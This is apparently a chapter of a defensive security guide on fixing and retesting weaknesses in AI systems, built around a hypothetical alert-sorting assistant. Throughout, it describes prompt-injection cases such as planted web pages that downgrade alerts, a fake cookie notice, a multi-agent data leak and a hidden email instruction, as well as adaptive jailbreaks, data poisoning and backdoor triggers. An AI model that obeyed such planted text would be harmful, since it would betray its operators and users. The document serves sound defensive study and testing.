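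## Remediation when the weakness lies in learned behaviour

Suppose the report on the alert-sorting assistant contains four findings. Anyone on the company's network can call the assistant without logging in. One of its software libraries has a published vulnerability. The account it uses to edit tickets can also delete them. An outsider's web page can make the assistant lower the severity of an alert.

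The owner can require a login, update the library and withdraw the right to delete tickets. Each fix has an obvious person to do it, and a tester can check that it is done. A company with a long list of AI findings should probably start with such fixes, because they are cheap and don't need repeating.

The weakness that the planted page exploits is harder to fix. The owner can make the attack fail more often or make a successful attack harmless, but no vendor has an update that completely stops a language model from following instructions planted in the text it processes.

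### Why SQL injection has a cure

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns security staff against treating the two as the same problem. He has noticed that many people with web application experience do this, and thinks it leads them to choose the wrong defences.

A database is designed to distinguish commands, which its engine executes, from data, which the engine stores or uses while executing them. A parameterised query works because the engine enforces this distinction.

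A language model does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. The developer's standing instructions, the alert and the retrieved web page reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it uses all of them to predict the next token. The developer can put markers around the web page and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but that instruction is just more text, and its effect depends on what the model learned in training. David C says that marking data, training models to favour instructions and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, and he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

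That forecast allows for improvement, and there has been plenty. But unlike the protection from a parameterised query, these gains can depend on how strong the attacker is. Claude Opus 5, for example, resisted one automated attacker well but a stronger one hardly at all.

Even a complete fix helps only where developers apply it. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Yet according to the *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, it was the most common finding in the company's 2024 tests of applications built on language models. It made up 19.4% of findings, ahead of prompt injection at 11.5%. These are shares of findings, not of websites, so the two claims could both be true. Still, some teams rushing to add a chatbot are evidently making a mistake that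 has had a known fix for years.

### Spectre and BGP

Conventional security also has a few weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove. Sinha and colleagues give two examples, Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

Spectre exploits a shortcut that modern processors use to save time. A processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in its cache, and another program can sometimes work out secrets from them by timing certain operations. Manufacturers could prevent this by removing the prediction, but their processors would be far slower. Instead, they and operating system developers have blocked particular versions of the attack.

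BGP is the protocol that networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. The protocol itself cannot check whether an announcement is true, so a network that announces somebody else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can receive their traffic. BGP is very hard to replace because the whole internet depends on it, so network operators use filters and extra checks instead.

Sinha and colleagues say that in cases like these the industry patches specific exploits where it can, makes attacks harder, and layers its defences so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system. The same approach suits prompt injection, although almost anyone can write a web page that carries out the attack, while exploiting Spectre takes a specialist. But the alert-sorter's owner has much more freedom to redesign the system than the people who run the internet have with theirs. Sinha and colleagues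 see a rare chance to settle on safer designs before insecure ones become as entrenched as BGP.

### Four layers of controls

Allahbakhsh and colleagues sort remedies into four layers. Resource controls protect servers, accounts and model files. Influence controls limit what an adversary can get into the model's inputs. Behavioural controls constrain what the model does, and objective controls protect the outcome if the model does the wrong thing anyway. The table applies one control from each layer to the planted page.

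| Layer | Control for the alert-sorter | Link it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A login on the assistant's interface, and updated libraries | None in this attack; it stops intruders from taking over the assistant's own software | The planted page, which needs no break-in |
| Influence | Software that removes instructions to AI assistants from retrieved pages | From the page to the model | Reworded instructions, false statements of fact, and text in email subject lines |
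| Behavioural | Ticket software that rejects any request from the assistant to lower a high rating | From the model's decision to the ticket | Misleading summaries, and alerts that start with a medium rating |
| Objective | A separate program that calls an analyst about every alert the detection rules rate high, whatever the ticket shows | From the ticket to the missed intrusion | Intrusions that the detection rules underrate, and analysts who trust the assistant's summary |

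Many owners want to begin with the influence layer, because filtering out bad text seems like the most direct fix. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. In the testers' results, the attack rarely worked with familiar domains, so a blunter control could be to stop the assistant from reading outside reports about new domains. But those reports are there to help analysts with new domains, which they know least about.

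The behavioural control in the table blocks the attack and also helps detect it. Each request that the ticket software rejects is a sign that the assistant has made a mistake or that somebody is steering it. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can expose them early. The intruder targeting the alert-sorter can't see the rejections and may keep trying.

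Counting layers is a poor way to judge a set of controls, because the number of layers and the layer each control is assigned to matter less than whether each control has its own source of information. The later check on downgrades cuts the projected success rate to 7%, but not if the check is a second model that relies on the assistant's explanation. An analyst who reads only the assistant's summary has the same weakness. The owner could list the second model as a behavioural control and the analyst as an objective one, and a single planted page might still get past both. Allahbakhsh and colleagues themselves put human confirmation in the behavioural layer in one passage and in the objective layer in another.

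They say human approval is a strong control when the person has independent evidence, can see where each claim came from and how uncertain it is, and has the time and authority to disagree. For the alert-sorter, the approval screen should therefore show the original alert and the detection rules' rating above the assistant's summary. Even with that screen, an analyst who has to approve a downgrade every 30 seconds won't be much of a safeguard.

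### Taking authority away

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers shouldn't have any tool that its owner wouldn't let a stranger use.

The rule is attractive because nobody has to predict what the model will do. But applied strictly, it would disable the alert-sorter, because intruders choose many of the domains, file names and subject lines in a security alert and have no right to edit tickets. A reasonable compromise would let the assistant raise a rating or add a note, but not lower a high rating. An intruder could still try to get harmless alerts rated high and bury the real one among them. That attack would at least be conspicuous, and limiting how many ratings the assistant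 can raise in an hour would help.

Two anonymous cases in Cobalt's 2025 report show where this kind of remedy works and where it doesn't. In one, testers tricked a fraud-detection system into revealing pieces of customers' personal data and the names of database tables. The fix included restricting the model to the data fields it needed, so that later attacks would reveal less. In the other, testers got an AI tutor to discuss human reproduction, which its owner considered inappropriate for its students. The harm was the text itself, and a tutor has to produce text to be useful. Cobalt recommended stricter input checks, better output filters and firmer instructions, which make such output less frequent but don't eliminate it.

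If the remaining risk is too high and the system can't work with less authority, David C says the job may not suit a language model. Not using one is sometimes the cheapest remedy, though vendors seldom suggest it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Some owners can't remove the authority because the assistant is there to use it. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a design for such cases called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. It builds on an idea of Willison's and splits the work between two language models. The version that *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes works roughly as follows:

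1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside content. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from a web page or email, a second model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
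5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's policies and refuses any call that breaks them.

CaMeL is the closest thing yet to a parameterised query for language models. Its two models can be fooled as easily as any others, but it limits the damage their mistakes can cause. One model reads the page containing the planted instructions but can't take actions, while the other decides what to do without seeing the page.

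The second model can still return a false value. Suppose the alert-sorter's plan is to look up the domain, ask the second model whether outside reports describe it as harmless, and lower the severity if they do. The intruder can then get the severity lowered with a page that states the domain is harmless, even if the page contains no instructions.

The owner could add a policy against lowering high ratings on the basis of outside web pages, but the labels would then have to track decisions as well as values. The word "low" is part of the plan, so it comes from a trusted source, and only the decision to use it depends on the page. Since intruders choose so much of what appears in an alert, a strict policy would also block almost every downgrade, and the owner might as well remove the permission to downgrade.

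In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack "branch steering" because the attacker chooses between branches that the plan already contains. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website without departing from the plan.

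### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The researchers switched off the policies on tool calls, so nearly all of this reduction came from keeping untrusted text out of the agents' plans.

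They also demonstrated an attack that got through. A user asked for a summary of some job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicants' database. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the hidden text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into a written request to a third agent, which sent messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker, even though each agent had kept to its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues blocked this attack by sending instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, which reduced its success rate to 0.0% in their tests.

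*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a less favourable trade-off between security and task completion for CaMeL. On a set of newly generated attacks, the success rate was 17.5% with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but with CaMeL the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests around 40 test cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against the filter, too few to show which blocks attacks better. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

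In the same study, every system scored zero on an older set of attacks, with or without a defence. An owner who tested a new defence only on those attacks could not have told whether it had any effect.

Other measurements of the cost vary with the task:

- *Computer use.* CaMeL works best when the planner can foresee the steps, which is difficult for an agent that has to find its way around a screen. Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that CAISI used.
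- *Processing.* *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. The model was a 2024 version of GPT-4o.
- *Engineering.* CaMeL needs its own interpreter, and its plans can't define new functions, as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that companies in regulated industries would want a machine-checked proof of its guarantees, and that an observer might still learn something from how long a plan takes to run.

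CaMeL may reduce usefulness less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their extended version with five models, and the stronger ones generally lost less of their usefulness, presumably because they write better plans. CaMeL will remain a bad fit for jobs in which the untrusted text determines the steps, such as "do whatever this customer's email asks". It is better suited to sorting alerts, because the assistant takes much the same steps each time.

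Training the model itself to ignore planted instructions would be far more convenient for the owner. *The Devil is in the Context* reports that 17.5% of attacks succeeded against SecAlign, a model trained this way, the same share as against the undefended system. The two systems used different models, so this doesn't show that the training had no effect, but it is a good reason not to rely on training alone.

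### Classifiers, poisoned data and copied models

For a classifier, the standard remedy is adversarial training. The developers attack their own model while training it and add the altered inputs to the training data with the correct labels. For the office door, they would add many pictures of people in patterned glasses, each labelled with the wearer's real identity. The classifier should then resist glasses of that kind, but an outsider might still fool it with something else, such as a scarf. Generating the attacks also slows training, and the resulting model is often less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the door may refuse more employees.

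Sinha and colleagues say that researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for over a decade with little progress on robustness. An owner who can't wait for a better classifier can require a PIN in addition to the classifier's check, though this takes each employee a few more seconds and some will forget their PINs.

When training data has been poisoned, the owner first has to find out which records the attacker planted, when they arrived, and which versions of the model learned from them. This is only possible if somebody kept a history of the data. The owner can then remove the records, go back to a version from before the poisoning, and retrain. If the alert-sorter learned from a month of false corrections, the version from before that month may be good enough until a new one is ready, so keeping old versions is an easy precaution.

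Retraining without the poisoned records removes their influence completely, as long as the owner has found them all and doesn't start from the poisoned model. Bitton and colleagues' test environment produced a new model every hour, so retraining there would be easy. The owner would also have to fix the SQL injection that let the attacker in, or the attacker would soon poison the data again. Retraining a large language model is far more expensive, and most companies that use one didn't train it and don't have the training data.

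Unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining by adjusting a finished model so that it behaves approximately as if it had never seen certain records. Owners should be slow to trust it as a remedy for poisoning. Like retraining, it depends on identifying the right records. It is also hard to check, because a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until the trigger appears, so a good score on ordinary inputs is no evidence that the trigger is gone. Testers who planted the poison themselves know the trigger, so they can measure how often it works before unlearning, after unlearning, and on a model retrained without the records. If someone else planted the poison and nobody has found the trigger, retraining or replacing the model is safer.

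Owners defend against model extraction mostly by limiting queries. Suppose a useful copy takes 100,000 queries and each account is limited to 1,000 a day. An attacker with one account would need 100 days, but could finish in a day with 100 accounts. The limit works only as well as the owner's defences against fake accounts, and a low limit will also annoy the best customers. Returning only an answer, without a confidence score, reveals less per query and also makes membership inference harder, although some customers need the score.

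A limit that discourages copying may do nothing against evasion, which took the winners of the phishing contest only a few hundred queries.

### How often companies fix AI findings

Much of the available data on remediation comes from companies that sell testing. One of them, Cobalt, publishes figures from its own tests each year, analysed by a research firm, the Cyentia Institute. *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language-model applications, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test.

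The fairest comparison is with another type of test, and Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports that customers fixed 38.4% of high-risk findings in AI applications and 77.3% in APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other. The report's more prominent figure, 86%, is the rate at which the typical organisation fixes its high-risk findings. It isn't comparable with these combined rates, because a few organisations with many neglected findings can lower a combined rate without affecting the typical one. Cobalt also says that two high-risk AI findings stay open for each one that a customer fixes, but a rate of 38.4% implies 1.6.

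The time to fix a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt considers this a good sign, on the grounds that customers used to fix only the easy problems and have now moved on to harder ones. That is plausible, but Cobalt called the 19 days a mean in its 2025 report and a median in its 2026 post, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. The new figure is close to the median of 39 days that organisations take to fix high-risk findings of all kinds, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). The AI findings that customers do fix therefore seem to take about as long as any others, and the main difference seems to be how many they never fix.

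Cobalt's chief technology officer blames faults inside the models, which customers often can't repair. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, he advises them to cut the models' access to data instead of waiting for vendors. The company's 2025 report also mentions pressure to launch quickly and organisations that decide to accept the risk.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 38%:

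- The data covers only companies that pay for penetration tests. They probably care more about security than most, so the rate elsewhere may be lower.
- Customers choose which applications to test, and may choose the ones that worry them.
- Cobalt began testing language-model applications in 2022 and demand has grown since, so the average AI finding has probably had less time to get fixed.
- Tests of AI applications also turn up ordinary flaws such as SQL injection. If customers fix those first, the rate for prompt injection is below 38%.
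- Cobalt sells the tests, and an alarming number helps it sell more.

Some of the gap between AI applications and APIs could also come from how testers word their findings. A customer who has removed every dangerous permission still can't close a finding that "the model is vulnerable to prompt injection".

### Paying to learn what everyone knows

A sceptical owner might question paying for such a test, because if planted text can steer any language model, showing that it can steer one more proves nothing new. The NCSC's advice seems to support this objection, since David C tells designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model has.

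The sceptic has a point about simple systems. An engineer with a list of the alert-sorter's permissions could have noticed in an afternoon that it could lower high ratings. If the owner was willing to remove that permission anyway, the 50 runs wasted money, and the testers should have spent the time on something else.

But most permissions are there for a reason, and an owner who removed all the risky ones would no longer have a useful assistant. A test helps the owner decide which actions to restrict. Nearly all the successful attacks used domains that were new to the company, so the owner could start by requiring an analyst's approval only for downgrades of alerts involving new domains. This could save most of the time analysts would spend approving every downgrade, but it would leave a smaller risk from familiar domains, and an intruder who noticed the change might compromise one of them.

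Some of an assistant's authority isn't on any list of permissions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count what the system can suppress, and what people are likely to accept from it, as part of its authority. If analysts approve nearly everything the alert-sorter recommends, it can in effect close alerts, even though its account doesn't have permission to. The owner can only find out whether this is happening by giving analysts some misleading summaries in an exercise and counting how many they approve.

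A list of permissions also doesn't show which combinations are dangerous. In Mandiant's test, the assistant's access to source code and its access to GitHub were each reasonable, and only an attack showed that together they made a leak possible. The client could have prevented the leak without changing the model, by allowing uploads only to the client's own repositories.

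## Retesting and how long a result stays valid

Suppose the alert-sorter's owner still allows the assistant to lower high ratings, because the analysts would otherwise spend two hours a day approving downgrades. The owner instead installs a filter that deletes instructions to AI assistants from retrieved web pages, and asks the testers to close the finding.

In a conventional retest, the testers repeat the exploit, confirm that it fails, and close the finding. PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires them to correct exploitable weaknesses and then repeat the penetration testing to verify the corrections (WithPCI, *11.4.4 Exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses found during penetration testing are corrected*).

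The tester needed only one string to retest the SQL injection because they knew how the repair worked, but nobody knows that much about how the filter works. If the attack using the original page now fails in all 50 runs, that shows the filter recognises that page. An intruder could still reword the instruction as a remark about company policy, or put it in an email's subject line, which this filter doesn't check.

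### Same input, varied inputs, adaptive tester

| Retest | What the testers do | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same input | Publish the original page again | This page no longer works |
| Varied inputs | Publish many new pages with the same aim but different wording and layout | The fix covers more than one page, at least for the variations they tried |
| Adaptive tester | Study the new filter, try to get past it, and revise the page after each failure | This tester couldn't beat the filter in the time available |

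The same-input retest is quick and should come first, since the testers don't need to write new pages if the old one still works. They should also check the retrieval log, in case the page has dropped out of the search results.

When testers vary the inputs, they should use pages that the developers haven't seen, or they may only be measuring how well the developers memorised the examples. *AutoPI* (2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a model to resist machine-generated attacks that clustered around two templates. The training evidently didn't protect the model against attacks unlike those in its training, since the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

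Testers have strong reason to adapt their attacks to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A fair objection is that people often helped create those attacks, which makes them hard for anyone else to repeat. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *AutoDojo* and built a much weaker automated attacker that doesn't know which defence it faces and sees only whether each attempt succeeded. A language model looks at a ranked list of past attempts, reasons about why some did better, and writes a new one. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, had blocked every standard attack on an agent running the old GPT-4o-mini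 model, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks got through.

Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of standard attacks near zero on that model, only Progent, which restricts the agent's actions, held up against AutoDojo. That is encouraging for controls that restrict actions, although AutoDojo makes few attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which the attacker knows the policy that the control enforces, and leaves open how a strong attack of this kind would turn out.

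*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar division between defences. It tested them against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Ordinary code can probably recognise a known secret more easily than an unjustified downgrade, so a filter may not work as well for the alert-sorter.

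The owner could have avoided much of this retesting by removing the permission. The testers could then have sent the ticket software a request to lower a high rating, confirmed that it was refused, and read the setting that caused the refusal.

The attack in an adaptive retest can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) attacked its own defence with an automated tool that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* doesn't count this in the defence's favour, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Testers can reduce the doubt about why an attack failed by running the same tool against the system with the defence switched off. If it fails there too, the tool is probably the problem.

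Even an effective attack tool may abandon a good technique too soon. *AutoPI* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one technique, in which planted text imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could presumably have used that technique too, so it must have spent too many attempts on others. Testers should therefore reserve some attempts for each major technique.

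### What fifty clean runs prove

Suppose the testers write new pages, run 50 independent trials against the filter, and see no failures. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each trial has probability p of failing, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 50 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The bound is one-sided because, after a clean result, the owner only needs to know how high the rate could still be.

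To show that the rate is below 1%, the testers put p = 0.01 into the same equation and solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 clean trials. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a good approximation, 6% for 50 trials and 1% for 300.

If the filter fails once, the testers need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same 1% bound. They have to plan for this beforehand, because they may otherwise be tempted to adjust the filter slightly, call the failed batch a rehearsal and start again. If the adjustments did nothing and the true failure rate stayed at 2%, there would be a 74% chance that at least one of three batches of 50 had no failures.

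The bound covers only the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. The original page worked mainly on alerts about domains new to the company. If only half of the 50 retest alerts involve such domains, only 25 clean trials apply to the case that matters most, and the bound rises to 11.3%. The testers should therefore use new domains in all 50. Likewise, 299 clean trials with false threat reports provide no evidence about instructions in email subject lines, which the intruder can use instead.

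No such bound applies to the adaptive retest, because each attempt depends on what the tester learned from the last one, and the next tester may have a better idea. The report should instead state how many hours and attempts the tester had and what they knew about the filter.

### Passing the retest by refusing to work

An assistant that sent every alert to an analyst would pass all three retests, but it would be useless, because the owner bought it to reduce the number of alerts analysts read. A filter that discards a whole page whenever one sentence looks suspicious can cause a milder version of this problem, since the assistant will have less evidence and may escalate many more harmless alerts.

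Testers therefore need to measure ordinary performance before and after the fix. OWASP calls this positive testing and recommends including the detection mechanisms, to check that harmless inputs don't trigger too many false alarms. The alert-sorter's owner has plenty of past alerts with known outcomes, so this test can be much larger than the attack test. It should include awkward cases, such as genuine threat reports that quote planted instructions as a warning. A crude filter would delete the passage the analyst most needs.

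Performance during an attack needs its own measurement. If planted text makes the assistant stop working on an alert, the intruder has delayed the response even though the alert wasn't downgraded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures both the attack success rate and how well an agent does its legitimate work with and without an attack. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* also counts how often the system asks a person for approval. That count is useful because a defence can look accurate by passing difficult decisions to a person.

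Refusals can change how models compare. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to get three Anthropic models to produce harmful text. One automated attack, which searches through many rewordings of a request, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Claude Fable 5. But Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5.

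Silence is a good response to a harmful request, so it should count as a success for Fable 5 in that test, but it should not count as one when the alert-sorter stays silent about an intrusion. Before the retest, the owner and the testers should agree on how much ordinary performance the owner is willing to lose. Ma and colleagues found that most of the ten defences they tested either made the agent considerably less useful or were insecure, so the owner will often have to accept some loss.

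### What makes a result stale

Payment-card businesses must repeat internal penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant change, according to WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* gives examples that include new equipment or software, major upgrades, and changes in where card data flows. A new model would probably count as a major upgrade. Adding a sentence to the assistant's system prompt could also change which instructions the model follows, even though the edit might not seem significant.

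Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the changes that can make an AI test result out of date, including those to the model, prompts, retrieved data, tools, permissions and memory. The retests in this table are suggestions for the alert-sorter, each scaled to what the change could affect.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | Proportionate retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or model version | It may respond differently to every attack | All saved attacks, new variations and ordinary alerts, then a few days with an adaptive tester |
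| New standing instructions | The model may treat retrieved text differently | Saved attacks and ordinary alerts before release |
| A new retrieval source | A different set of people can now put text in front of the model | Check who can write to it, then plant test documents there |
| Ordinary additions to an existing source | The planted page may rank higher or lower | A small scheduled sample |
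| A new tool | It may complete an attack path that previously led nowhere | Redraw the paths, then adaptive testing of those that use the tool |
| A wider permission | It may turn a behavioural susceptibility into a penetration | Direct requests to the tool, then every attack that only the missing permission had stopped |
| Accumulated memory | Old notes may influence new decisions | Compare the live memory with an empty one on the same alerts, using a copy of the system |

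A model update deserves the largest retest, even if the developer describes it as an improvement. When Franco combined the two attack methods he used on all three models, 5.76% of attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. He used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the new target may not explain the whole increase. His attacks also sought harmful text and were not indirect prompt injections. Still, an owner who had tested with Fable 5 would be unwise to assume the result also applied to Fable 5.1.

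A result can also become outdated even if the system stays the same. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used attacking models of increasing ability, from Gemini Flash 3.6 to Gemini 4 Argon, and found that defenders' measured robustness fell as the attackers improved. An unchanged system therefore still needs occasional retesting with current tools.

### Yearly tests and automated ones

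The alert-sorter learns from its analysts' corrections every month, so a yearly test could examine only one of twelve versions. More frequent testing has to be largely automatic. This is usually a regression test, which reruns a saved set of attacks and ordinary tasks whenever something changes, and can block the release if the results get worse. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend running such tests before deployment and monitoring the live system for suspicious tool use and changes in failure rates.

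If a saved attack still works 1% of the time, a nightly set of 50 runs will miss it about 61% of the time. The owner can combine results from several nights if nothing has changed in between. NVISO says a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero make regression runs easier to reproduce but don't remove the need to check behaviour.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more ambitious programme for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes text to plant, a simulator returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacker revises the text several times before finalising it. In one attack, an email in the user's inbox contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

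After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the update to all users. OpenAI also reports that the attacker found strategies its human testers hadn't, which is good evidence that automation can discover attacks as well as repeat them. But the post doesn't include success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the agent became. Most owners can't retrain their model or read all of its reasoning, but they could run a public tool such as AutoDojo against a test copy of their system.

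A yearly test by people should concentrate on what automated tests miss. OWASP notes that tools for testing evasion often rely on published attacks, so they may miss a new method. A regression test also covers only the routes that existed when somebody wrote it. If the alert-sorter's owner connects a shared mailbox in March, the attacks in the saved web pages may keep failing every night even though anyone with the mailbox's address can now send the assistant instructions. A program that checks only the severity field will also miss an attack that leaves the severity unchanged but removes the evidence of an intrusion from the analyst's summary.
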